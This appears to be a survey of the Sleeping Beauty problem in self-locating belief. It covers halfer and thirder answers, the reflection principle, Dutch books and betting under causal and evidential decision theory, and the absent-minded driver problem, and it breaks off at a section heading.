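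Vincent Conitzer found a case in which this halfer rule gives a strange answer. The experimenters toss two coins and wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday whatever the result. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which coin she is looking at. On Sunday her credence that the coins match is 1/2. If she sees heads, the rule discards only the possibility that both coins landed tails. One of the three remaining combinations is a match, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees tails, so she becomes more confident that the coins differ whichever face she sees. A thirder instead counts the wakings at which she would see heads. There are two if both coins landed heads and one in each of the two mixed cases. Two of these four wakings occur when the coins match, so her credence in a match stays at 1/2.

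### Two rules for locating oneself

The thirder's answer is an instance of a general rule, the *self-indication assumption* (SIA). An agent who follows it weights each situation she might be in by the expected number of times it occurs. Beauty's possible situations are heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. Each has a 1/2 chance of occurring once and otherwise doesn't occur, so each has weight 1/2, and she gives each probability 1/3.

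Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), she reasons as if she were drawn at random from the observers in her own world who belong to a chosen *reference class*. There is only one Beauty, so the draw has to be from her wakings instead, a refinement that Nick Bostrom proposed. The draw is certain to pick the Monday waking if the coin landed heads, and picks Monday or Tuesday with probability 1/2 each if it landed tails. These are the Lewisian halfer's credences, and if she conditionalizes on its being Monday, she gets his credence of 2/3 in heads.

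SSA makes her answer depend on what she puts in the reference class. Suppose she includes her waking on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. After heads, one of her two wakings is part of the experiment, and after tails two of her three are. Once she realises that this waking is part of the experiment, her credence in heads is

(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 3/7.

If she adds a large number of other people's wakings to the class, it approaches 1/3. Under SIA, the additions make no difference.

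Both rules give extreme answers if the experimenters wake her a million times after tails. Under SIA, she is almost certain of tails as soon as she wakes. Under SSA, her credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes, but she becomes almost certain of heads if she then learns that it is Monday.

### Why her credence should change after Sunday

If the thirder is right, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday and 1/3 on Monday, and she can foresee the change. This appears to violate Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, which he published in 1984. In symbols,

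P_now(A | P_later(A) = p) = p.

If someone is certain that a report she will read tomorrow will leave her 70% confident that a bridge is safe, she should be 70% confident of that today. This principle assumes that she expects to update rationally and not to lose any evidence. Beauty knows on Sunday that on Monday she will assign heads a probability of 1/3, so it seems that she should already do so on Sunday, which is absurd for a fair coin that nobody has tossed.

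One response is that waking does give Beauty evidence. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, adds a fourth situation, heads and Tuesday, in which Beauty is asleep. Before taking into account that she is awake, she gives each of the four situations a probability of 1/4. Waking rules out heads and Tuesday, and conditionalizing raises each of the other three to 1/3. She learns "I am awake today", which has a prior probability of 3/4 in Milano's model. Elga had thought that she learned nothing, since she was already certain that she would be awake on Monday, but when she wakes she doesn't know that today is Monday.

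If α is Beauty's prior credence that it is Monday given heads, her credence in heads on waking is α ÷ (1 + α). The thirder sets α at 1/2, and Lewis's answer requires α to be 1. Milano objects that with α at 1, Beauty would be certain that she is awake if it is Tuesday, although the experimenters may let her sleep through that day. Lewis could answer that his figures apply to Beauty once she already knows she is awake.

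A more general worry about this approach is that Beauty never had those prior credences. On Sunday she was certain that it was Sunday, and she could never observe herself sleeping through Tuesday. Milano compares her to a traveller who packs a sweater because Vienna is forecast to be cold when he arrives. He can't yet observe that it is cold today in Vienna, but he can already have a credence that it is, conditional on today being the day of his visit. It also isn't odd to give credence to something one could never observe, since people buy travel insurance in case they die in a crash.

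This explains why her credence changes on waking, but not why she shouldn't lower it on Sunday, when she can see the change coming. Frank Arntzenius's explanation is that she loses track of time, and Winkler illustrates it with a case that involves no drugs. A man's town sounds a siren at 7:00 a.m. if snow has closed the schools. He wakes early, without a clock, and his credence that the schools are closed is 1/2. As the silence continues, he grows less confident, because it may already be past seven. Suppose that at 6:59, ignoring the silence, he would think it equally likely to be before or after seven. The silence rules out one possibility, that it is after seven and there was a siren. Three equally likely possibilities remain: it is before seven and there will be a siren, it is before seven and there won't be, or it is after seven and there wasn't one. His credence in a closure is therefore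 1/3. He could have predicted earlier that it would be lower at 6:59, but that gave him no reason to lower it in advance.

The principle applies only to moments that the man can recognise when they arrive, and he won't know when it is 6:59. If he picks the moment when it is light enough to see his dresser, the expected value of his credence at that moment is 1/2, as the principle requires. Beauty can't recognise Monday, even under the description "my first waking after Sunday", because when she wakes she can't tell whether this is the first one. If the experimenters tell her that it is Monday, the principle applies again, and the thirder's credence returns to 1/2.

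A third group of philosophers blame the updating rule. Joseph Halpern distinguishes the probability of heads given that it is Monday from the probability of heads given that Beauty learns it is Monday. Winkler replies that these differ only if nobody has told Beauty beforehand that she will learn the day. Christopher Meacham suggested that ordinary conditional reasoning doesn't apply to self-locating claims, and became a double halfer.

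Michael Titelbaum tries to reach an answer using claims whose truth doesn't change from day to day. In his "Technicolor Beauty" variant, a friend rolls a die on Sunday night. If the number is odd, he plans to show Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and if it is even, the reverse. Beauty can then refer to today as, for example, "the day of the red paper" without knowing the date. The coin and the die have four equally likely combinations. If she sees red, she can rule out heads with an even number, because then she would have seen only blue. Only one of the remaining three combinations includes heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Seeing blue gives the same result. Since the colour seems irrelevant to the coin, Titelbaum concludes that the answer without any paper is 1/3 too.

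Zhang accepts both of these figures but objects that "she sees red" and "she sees blue" overlap. After tails she sees both colours, so each event has probability 3/4, and the figures are consistent with a credence of 1/2 in heads before she sees any paper. But on Zhang's account, Beauty's credence in heads then drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when she sees the paper, whatever its colour, much as the double halfer's did with Conitzer's coins.

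### Updating with an unreliable memory

Halfers can agree with thirders about the evidence. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, accepts that when Beauty wakes, her present evidence supports heads only to degree 1/3. He thinks her credence should be 1/2 anyway, because her earlier beliefs should also constrain what she believes now. In his version of the experiment, the experimenters reset her memory only if the coin lands tails.

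If Beauty's memory were safe, Schwarz's replacement for conditionalization would determine what she should believe on waking. Under this rule, her new credence that something is true should equal her old credence that it would be true after the update, given the evidence she would then have. On Sunday she is certain that it will be Monday when she next wakes, so she should wake certain that it is Monday and give heads 1/2. Schwarz calls this view *steadfast halfing*. After tails, however, the memory reset would make her just as certain on Tuesday that it is Monday. Schwarz concludes that on Sunday she should consider both wakings when choosing how to update, and judge the resulting beliefs by their expected accuracy.

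The result then depends on how she combines the two wakings after tails. Let x be her credence in heads and measure inaccuracy by the square of her error. If she averages over the wakings in each outcome, she minimizes

½(1 − x)² + ½x²,

which gives x = 1/2. If she adds them up, the error after tails counts twice. She then minimizes ½(1 − x)² + x², which gives x = 1/3. So on this approach, the choice between 1/2 and 1/3 comes down to averaging or adding.

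Schwarz argues for averaging with a story about Fred, who lives on a planet with two moons. While Fred sleeps, a machine will destroy his body and recreate it on one moon. If a coin lands tails, it will also make a copy on the other moon. Adding would give Fred credence 2/3 in tails when he wakes. He could foresee this the night before, so it would violate the reflection principle. Adding would also make people steadily more confident in any theory on which they keep splitting into copies, even without relevant evidence. Thirders can resist the appeal to reflection because Fred wakes without knowing which moon he is on, so he has lost track of his place much as Beauty has lost track of the day. The objection about splitting seems harder for them to answer.

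Averaging also gives the Lewisian result that Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. Schwarz traces the long dispute to a disagreement about whether rational belief must match one's present evidence. On this account, Elga and Lewis answered different questions. Elga's 1/3 is the credence that Beauty's present evidence supports, and Lewis's 1/2 is the credence she should reach by revising her beliefs from Sunday.

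Kenny Easwaran asked Schwarz what Beauty should believe on Wednesday, a question Schwarz finds surprisingly hard to answer in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*. The intuitive answer is that her credence in heads should be 1/2, so thirders have to explain why it goes from 1/2 to 1/3 and back, which they can do fairly easily. When she wakes on Wednesday, she can rule out that her previous waking was on Monday after tails. The remaining possibilities are Monday after heads and Tuesday after tails, which the thirder considered equally likely, so her credence returns to 1/2. A Lewisian halfer gave these two possibilities credences of 1/2 and 1/4, so the same elimination raises her credence in heads to 2/3.

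Schwarz accepts that result for Fred if the copy on the first moon dies in the night after tails. Fred could then reasonably treat his survival as evidence for heads. But Beauty survives whichever way the coin lands, so Schwarz leans towards 1/2 for her. If she reasons evidentially, she expects her credence on Wednesday to be whatever she plans for it to be. She is equally confident in heads and tails, so she should plan to have a credence of 1/2. For a causal reasoner, Schwarz offers only an analogy with a bet whose one stable price is 1/2, and he isn't sure how to prove the result directly.

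### If Beauty dreams

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, tries to refute Lewis from premises Lewis accepted. Suppose that early on both Monday and Tuesday morning Beauty has a lucid dream, in which she knows she is dreaming and can reason well. She has it whichever way the coin landed, so on Lewis's principle her credence in heads is still 1/2. She doesn't know what day it is, so she gives some credence to heads-and-Tuesday. Her credence in heads-and-Monday, x, is therefore less than 1/2.

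When the experimenters wake her, Beauty rules out the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. If x was her earlier credence that the coin landed heads and it is Monday, her credence in heads becomes x ÷ (x + 1/2), which is less than 1/2 for any x below 1/2. If she had given heads and Tuesday a credence of 0.1, x would be 0.4 and her credence in heads would become about 0.44. If she had thought all four combinations of coin and day equally likely, it would become 1/3.

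A Lewisian could object that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans replies that such a dream gives her no evidence about the coin. The objector must therefore allow two women with the same relevant evidence to have different credences because one of them dreamed. A Beauty who hasn't dreamed can also work out what she would have believed if she had, and it is hard to see why she shouldn't adopt the same credence.

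The argument applies to Zhang's Beauty, because the experimenters erase her memory after every waking and she conditionalizes. It doesn't apply to Schwarz's Beauty, because she keeps her memory if the coin lands heads and would then remember Monday in a Tuesday dream. So if she remembers nothing after Sunday, she can, while still asleep, rule out the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads.

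Ackermans therefore attacks Schwarz's averaging rule itself, showing that it gives different answers depending on when the experimenters erase Beauty's memory. It gives 1/2 if they erase it only on Monday night after tails, as in Schwarz's version. It gives 1/3 in Lewis's version, where they always erase it on Monday night, and 3/7 in Elga's, where they also erase any Tuesday waking. The answers differ because the rule includes any later waking whose beliefs come directly from her Sunday state, which Wednesday's do if the drug has erased everything since Sunday. SSA also gave 3/7 with Wednesday in the reference class, for the same reason.

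This is hard to defend, since on Monday and Tuesday Beauty knows that it isn't Wednesday. Ackermans strengthens the objection by supposing that after tails the experimenters wake her on a million days and tell her the date on all of them except Monday and Tuesday. Averaging then gives the two uninformed wakings so little weight that it implies she should be about 99.9998% sure of heads when she wakes on Monday. Schwarz had admitted that he had no fully general rule for such cases.

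Ackermans's repair is to average only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. This gives 1/2 in all three versions, though a Beauty who dreams still ends up at 1/3. But on Sunday she should arguably also care how accurate she will be after she learns that it is Monday. She will learn this equally often after heads and after tails, so she would like her credence in heads to be 1/2 at that point. If she wakes with a credence of 1/2, however, the Lewisian update will take her to 2/3. If she weights both stages equally and uses squared errors, the best compromise is to wake with a credence of about 0.42. The exact figure depends on those choices, but the best compromise is still below 1/2 if she weights the stages unequally.

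Double halfers escape the dreaming argument because they don't conditionalize when they wake. Under the halfer rule, all the credence that was on heads and Tuesday moves to heads and Monday, so heads stays at 1/2. Ackermans tests that rule with someone who knows only that it is June and thinks every date equally likely. A stranger tosses a coin and will kill him within five seconds if it lands heads, unless it is June 1. Five seconds later he is still alive. If he conditionalized, his credence in heads would fall to 1/31. The halfer rule keeps heads at 1/2 and puts that whole half on June 1, so he becomes slightly more than 50% confident that it is June 1.

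## Bets offered to Sleeping Beauty before and after she sleeps

Several philosophers have tried to settle what Beauty should believe by imagining that she is offered bets. If an answer would lead her to lose money needlessly, that seems to count against it. The usual test is whether a bookie could make a *Dutch book* against her, which is a set of bets that she would find acceptable as each is offered, but that together lose her money whatever happens.

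Christopher Hitchcock published the best-known Dutch book against halfers in 2004, and Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives the figures. On Sunday the bookie sells Beauty a bet for $15 that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking he sells her a bet for $10 that pays $20 if it landed heads. If the coin lands heads, she wakes once, losing $15 on the Sunday bet and gaining $10 on the waking bet. If it lands tails, she wakes twice, gaining $15 on the Sunday bet and losing $10 on each waking bet. She loses $5 overall in either case.

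| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday waking | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday waking | no bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A halfer who follows CDT considers each of these bets fair, and the bookie could make her want them by adding a cent to each payoff. She accepts them all and loses about $5 overall, whichever way the coin lands.

The waking bet alone creates the conflict with her plan, and the Sunday bet only makes the loss certain. Judged on Sunday, accepting the waking bet every time she wakes is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5, because she would lose twice after tails, so she would plan to refuse it. When she wakes, she considers a single bet at even odds and takes it, although neither her goals nor her credence in heads has changed since Sunday.

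Hitchcock's bookie knows no more than Beauty does. He could go through the experiment beside her, taking the same drug, and still offer the right bets. Hitchcock contrasts this with an unfair book against thirders, which requires the bookie to know that it is Monday. On Sunday, the bookie sells Beauty a bet for $15 that pays $30 on heads. On Monday only, he sells her one for $20 that pays $30 on tails. A thirder who thinks tails twice as likely as heads would accept the second bet and lose $5 either way. But if Beauty knows how the bookie operates, she can infer from the second offer that it is Monday, so her credence in tails drops to 1/2 and she refuses. Hitchcock's own book works even if the bookie explains the scheme to her on Sunday.

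### Four ways of deciding whether to bet

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can accept a bet that wins her x if the coin landed tails and costs her y if it landed heads. On Sunday she would plan to accept it if ½ × 2x exceeds ½ × y, that is, if 2x > y.

When she wakes, her choice depends on her credence in heads, h, and on her decision theory. If she follows CDT, she considers only what this acceptance would cause. Whatever she does at the other waking after tails adds the same amount to both of her options, so it cancels out. She accepts if

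(1 − h) × x > h × y.

If she follows EDT, accepting now is evidence that she also accepts at the other waking, where she is in exactly the same position. She therefore expects 2x after tails, and accepts if

(1 − h) × 2x > h × y.

Putting h = 1/3 for a thirder and h = 1/2 for a halfer gives four rules.

| | Value of accepting | Accepts if | Same as the Sunday plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder, CDT | ⅔x − ⅓y | 2x > y | Yes |
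| Halfer, EDT | ½(2x) − ½y | 2x > y | Yes |
| Halfer, CDT | ½x − ½y | x > y | No |
| Thirder, EDT | ⅔(2x) − ⅓y | 4x > y | No |

To match the plan, Beauty must count the second tails waking exactly once. A thirder counts it in her credence, and a follower of EDT counts it in the payoff. A halfer who follows CDT doesn't count it at all. If a bet wins $10 at each tails waking and loses $15 after heads, she turns it down, although it is worth $2.50 ex ante. Hitchcock's waking bet wins $10 after heads and loses $10 at each tails waking. She is indifferent to it, although the plan is to refuse it because the two tails losses add up to $20. Frank Arntzenius pointed out in 2002 that a halfer who follows EDT would refuse this bet, since she counts both losses.

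A thirder who follows EDT counts the second waking twice, so she is too willing to bet on tails. Briggs used this to construct a set of bets on which she is sure to lose, and Zhang reproduces them. On Sunday the bookie offers a fair bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking he offers another that wins $5 on tails and loses $20 on heads. When she wakes, she values accepting at ⅔ × $10 − ⅓ × $20 = $0, so she accepts if he adds a small bonus. Leaving the bonus aside, she loses $5 either way, because she wins $15 and loses $20 if the coin lands heads, and loses $15 and wins $5 twice if it lands tails.

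Milano argues that thirders avoid Dutch books of this kind because, properly modelled, they satisfy the standard Bayesian principles. This argument applies to a thirder who follows CDT, but a thirder who also multiplies the payoff by the number of wakings can still be Dutch-booked, even if she updates well.

Conitzer notes that Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a way to guarantee that Lewisian halfers lose money, whether they follow EDT or CDT. Beauty is told that it is Monday and then offered a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Her credence in heads is now 2/3, so the bet looks fair to her. If she also took Hitchcock's Sunday bet, she loses $5 however the coin lands. EDT and CDT agree here because she faces the Monday bet only once. A double halfer's credence in heads stays at 1/2 on Monday, so she refuses the bet.

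### Rooms of different colours

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. The argument uses Dutch books and also *scoring rules*, which measure how inaccurate a set of credences is. According to Conitzer, a version published in 2010 proves that both of these combinations are immune to Dutch books, in the original problem and in variants of it. For a bet that pays X in a world with N wakings, both kinds of agent accept if the sum over worlds of

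(ex ante probability of the world) × N × X

is greater than zero. The proof assumes, however, that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

Conitzer designed an experiment without this feature. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and sees the colour of her room each time. On Tuesday she doesn't remember waking on Monday. One fair coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

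On Sunday, the bookie offers her a bet for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet for $24 that pays $33 if the second coin landed "opposite". He offers nothing in a grey room. The table shows her net gains if she accepts every bet.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
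| Sunday bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Monday bet | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday bet | no bet | +$9 | +$9 | no bet |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

If she wakes in a white room, she can rule out "black, then grey". In each of the other three sequences she sees a white room exactly once, so both halfers and thirders should give each of them credence 1/3. Under CDT, the waking bet is therefore worth ⅔ × $9 − ⅓ × $24 = −$2, so she refuses it.

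If she follows EDT, she treats accepting in a white room as strong evidence that she accepts in a black one, because the two colors play symmetrical roles. She expects to win $18 if the second coin came up "opposite" and lose $24 otherwise, so she values the bet at ⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = $4. By the same reasoning she accepts in a black room, and she also took the Sunday bet, which is worth $1. She is therefore certain to lose $2 overall.

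Judged on Sunday, accepting the waking bet whenever the bookie offers it is worth −$3. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), accepting looks better to Beauty in the white room because she counts the black-room bet in the sequences where it wins, but has just ruled out "black, then grey", the only sequence where it loses. Thirders have the same credences here, so halfing can't be the cause.

Conitzer finds it implausible to defend EDT by denying that a choice in one room is evidence about a choice in the other. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of a difference between the two sides, such as poor hearing in one ear. Beauty might learn from a brain scan that separate parts of her brain decide in white rooms and black rooms, which would protect her from the Dutch book. But a scan could equally show that colour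 doesn't influence her decisions, and one such case is enough for a Dutch book against EDT.

The Dutch book doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who think alike, can't communicate and share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have been in a white room and the other whenever she would have been in a black one. If both follow EDT, they lose the same $2 between them. Conitzer is less sure that this shows irrationality, because separate agents who each reason well can reach a result that is bad for all of them. He adds that these women, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, want exactly the same thing.

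### Games whose payoffs add up

The colours cause no problem for a thirder who follows CDT. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proves that she maximizes her ex ante expected payout in every *additive* game. A game is additive if Beauty's choices do not affect how often she wakes or what she observes, and the effect of each choice on her total payout does not depend on her other choices. A halfer who follows CDT sometimes fails to maximize her ex ante expected payout in such games.

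The proof resembles the sum for the woman with the umbrella. In an additive game, Beauty's expected payout before she sleeps is a sum over her possible wakings. Each waking adds the probability of the coin result that leads to it times the payoff from what she does there. If she is a thirder, her credences in the wakings she can't tell apart are proportional to those probabilities, so the act with the highest expected payoff when she wakes also maximizes what those wakings add to the sum. A halfer splits the probability of tails between two wakings and so gives each too little weight.

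Suppose Beauty can press Left, which pays $3 at a heads waking, or Right, which pays $2 at a tails waking. Before she sleeps, always pressing Right is worth ½ × $4 = $2, and always pressing Left is worth $1.50. At each waking, however, a halfer who follows CDT values Left at $1.50 and Right at $1, so she presses Left. If Left pays $5 instead, always pressing Left becomes the better policy, worth $2.50. A thirder who follows EDT still presses Right, because she values Left at ⅓ × $5 ≈ $1.67 and Right at ⅔ × $4 ≈ $2.67.

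In games that are not additive, a poor result may have nothing to do with Beauty's beliefs. James Shaw designed a game that seemed to favour halfers. Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and presses Left or Right each time. After heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. After tails, she gets $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If she presses a mixture, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right. Before she sleeps, the expected value of always pressing Left is $250. A thirder who follows CDT, and assumes that she presses the same button at all her other wakings, calculates that Right is worth $20 more, whichever button that is. She therefore always presses Right and gets only $200.

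Conitzer answers with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. She again assumes that her other two choices match. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her payout from $200 to $300. If both are Right, it raises her payout from nothing to $100. So under CDT she presses Right every time and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have paid $200. Nobody disputes that her credence in each day should be 1/3.

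A mistaken belief can even earn Beauty more money. Conitzer adds a biased coin that lands heads with probability 99%. After heads she plays the game just described, and after tails she gets $100 for each press of Left. If her credences are correct, she still presses Right every time, which is worth $99 ex ante. If she has them backwards and is 99% sure of tails, she presses Left every time, which is worth $201. Making more money therefore cannot in general show that a credence is right. Conitzer thinks additive games are a better test because in them Beauty doesn't need to coordinate with her other wakings, and he takes his theorem as some support for thirding.

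### A bet settled once per experiment

In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern (2004) gives a Dutch book against thirders that uses a different way of settling bets. On Sunday Beauty buys a bet for $15 that pays $30 on heads. At each waking the bookie offers her a bet for $20 that pays $30 on tails, but they settle it only once per experiment, even if she accepts it twice. A thirder who bets according to her credence finds the waking bet fair, because ⅔ × $10 − ⅓ × $20 = $0. But she loses $5 overall either way, since after heads she wins $15 and loses $20, and after tails she loses $15 and wins $10.

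Halpern uses the example to ask which betting game is the right one. Suppose Beauty guesses how the coin landed each time she wakes and gets $1 for every correct guess. She should always guess tails, which earns her $1 on average, compared with 50 cents for always guessing heads. Halpern thinks she should do this even if she considers heads and tails equally likely. If she can win only $1 per experiment, with 50 cents for each correct guess after tails, she should be indifferent. In a third game, the bookie approaches her at only one waking, and someone else chooses which one if the coin landed tails. The choice of game makes no difference in ordinary cases, but it does when an agent doesn't know what time it is.

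Whether a thirder who follows CDT loses money to Halpern's Dutch book depends on what happens if she accepts only once after tails. If a single acceptance is enough, she can't settle on always accepting, because if she expects to accept at the other waking, accepting now gains her nothing after tails and costs her $20 after heads. If each acceptance counts for half the bet, the game is additive and she refuses, since ⅔ × $5 is less than ⅓ × $20. If the bet counts only when she accepts both times, she can lose, but the value of accepting at one waking then depends on what she does at the other, as in the game with three wakings. A thirder who follows EDT assumes that she accepts both times, so she finds the bet fair under all three rules and loses $5.

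### What the losses show about belief

Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argued in 2006 that credences and betting odds can differ in cases like Beauty's. If so, the odds she should accept don't directly show how confident she should be. For example, a halfer who follows EDT gives heads credence 1/2 but won't bet on it at even odds.

Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, agrees that odds and credences can differ, for instance when someone bets that she won't bet today. But he rejects this as a defence of halfing. He thinks Beauty should follow causal decision theory, and that a halfer who does so should take Hitchcock's kind of bet even though she is sure to lose money. In his view, this loss does not make her irrational.

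Schwarz compares Sleeping Beauty to someone playing a game with a clone. A coin toss determines whether two boxes, one for each player, both contain $60 or are both empty. If you open your box, you keep the $60 or pay $40 if it is empty. You also pay $40 if your clone opens an empty box. Whatever the clone does, opening your box is worth ½ × $60 − ½ × $40 = $10 more to you on average than leaving it shut. But if you both open your boxes, you can expect to lose $10, while if neither of you does, you lose nothing. Schwarz thinks you should open the box, since you cannot control what your clone does. If you both open your boxes, a side bet that wins $75 if they are empty and loses $65 if they are full turns the expected loss of $10 into a certain loss of $5.

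Beauty faces the same figures if each waking bet wins $60 on heads and loses $40 on tails.

| | Accepts at the other waking, if there is one | Refuses at the other waking, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts now | −$10 | +$10 |
| Refuses now | −$20 | $0 |

Accepting is $10 better in both columns. Schwarz adds that if refusing were the rational choice, Beauty would know that she also refuses at any other waking. Accepting only this time would then be worth $10, so refusing would not be best.

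The comparison shows that someone with perfectly good credences can suffer a sure loss, because nobody thinks that the player with the box should doubt that the coin was fair. A thirder can reply that Beauty, unlike this player, can avoid the loss by having a credence of 1/3, without changing her decision theory. This supports 1/3 but is not decisive, since an obviously wrong credence also removed a loss in Conitzer's game with the biased coin.

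Zhang agrees with Schwarz that Beauty should be a halfer, but he thinks she should follow EDT, whereas Schwarz favours CDT. One of his reasons is that CDT normally applies when the other relevant facts are already fixed, as in Newcomb's problem, whereas on Monday Beauty has not yet made Tuesday's choice. But her choice on Monday has no causal influence on Tuesday's, because the drug erases her memory of it. Zhang also says that a Beauty who foresees the loss could refuse to join the experiment. That would save her money, but it wouldn't tell her what to do once she is awake and offered the bet. Being a halfer who follows EDT is also one of the combinations that lose money in Conitzer's coloured rooms.

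Conitzer accepts that a determined halfer can still resist these arguments. She can say that once she is awake, she should maximize her expected payout according to her current beliefs and no longer care what looked best before she slept. To set aside the other wakings, Conitzer imagines a Beauty who receives chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the very near future. In an additive game, her choices should then reflect only her beliefs. But he doubts that the example helps much, because we may learn no more from such a simplified case than from asking for her credence directly.

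Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that there is no correct *purely* self-locating credence for bets to reveal. Such a credence concerns where one is within a single possible world, when every fact about that world is already settled. Adlam imagines scientists replacing someone with five copies and randomly assigning them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. The copies spend a year in comas, fed in proportion to their numbers. On waking, before learning her weight, each copy bets on which number she has. They can't tell themselves apart, so all must bet the same way. If they want to maximize their total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two of them will be right. If they care about one another in proportion to body mass, and the heaviest outweighs the two lightest together, they should bet on 10.

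In both cases, the weights they give to one another's winnings determine the probabilities they should bet with. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, purely self-locating credences only encode an agent's goals. Ordinary credences are different, because someone who has decided to win as much as possible on a loaded die still has to find out how it is loaded.

Adlam also applies the argument to different times in one person's life. Suppose Beauty learns that the coin landed tails, and bets at each waking on whether it is Monday or Tuesday, with a good dinner that evening as the prize. If she cares equally about both evenings, she should bet as if the days were equally likely, but if she cares more about Tuesday's dinner, she should bet on Tuesday. On Adlam's view, neither preference is irrational, so she is not rationally required to give the two days equal credence.

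Adlam sets the original problem aside because it is mixed, since heads and tails are different possible worlds but the two tails wakings belong to the same one. She remarks in a footnote, though, that her thesis seems to favour double halfing. She allows that there may be a rational way to divide credence between whole worlds, and holds that an agent may then divide each world's share among its locations in any way. With 1/2 on heads, Beauty could divide the other 1/2 between Monday and Tuesday in any proportion. A thirder would object to giving heads 1/2.

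## The absent-minded driver

The absent-minded driver's choices affect how often he has to choose, whereas Sleeping Beauty's bets did not affect how often she woke. He reaches a second exit only if he drives past the first. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) introduces him in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

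Piccione and Rubinstein use the word *absent-mindedness* only for this kind of forgetting, in which an agent can't tell apart two moments in the same course of events. It differs from forgetting a fact, such as how a coin landed, and it doesn't require a bad memory. A driver at the 17th exit of a long highway may picture every exit perfectly and still be unable to tell which one he has reached.

### The best plan

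If the driver always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. Choosing between these two plans at random in the bar doesn't help, since his expected payoff is then an average of 0 and 1. But he can do better by tossing a coin at each exit. He then gets home with probability 1/4 and reaches the motel with probability 1/4, so his expected payoff is 1.25.

More generally, let p be the probability with which he continues at each exit. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice. The ex ante value of his policy is

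V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this function, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where V is 4/3. So the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3. John Isbell proved in 1957 that only an absent-minded agent can gain from randomizing in this way.

### Why he seems to change his mind

The conflict arises even if the driver has no coin to toss. His best plan is then to continue, which gets him 1. When he sees an exit, he knows that he would pass both, so he gives credence 1/2 to each. Leaving now would get him 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, an average of 2, so he wants to leave. But if he would leave whenever he sees an exit, he can never have passed one. He must then be at the first exit, where he should continue, which brings him back to his original plan.

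Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who follows the best plan is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second. If he weights each exit by his chance of reaching it, as a thirder would, his credence that he is at the first exit is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5.

Suppose he now reviews his whole policy and considers continuing with some new probability p, both here and at any later exit. If this is the first exit, the new policy is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. If it is the second, he gets 1 for continuing and 4 for leaving, so the policy is worth 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

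3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. Switching to 1/3 seems to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. He has the same goals as in the bar, and he always knew that he would reach an exit.

The apparent gain from switching depends on his having followed the old plan until now. He gives credence 2/5 to being at the second exit because he assumes that he passed the first with probability 2/3. But if he switches to 1/3 whenever he sees an exit, he will switch at the first one too, which lowers his expected payoff to V(1/3) = 1. His credences also have to change, because a driver who continues less often reaches the second exit less often. With the new credences, he wants to revise his policy again.

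| Continues with probability | Ex ante value | Credence in first exit | On review, would rather continue with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 9/13 | 4/9 |

In general, a driver who has been continuing with probability p has credence 1/(1 + p) that he is at the first exit, and prefers to continue with probability (4 − 3p)/6. These probabilities are equal only when p = 4/9, so the only plan he would not revise on reaching an exit is to leave with probability 5/9. Its ex ante value is 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the plan he made in the bar.

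### Changing one act instead of the whole policy

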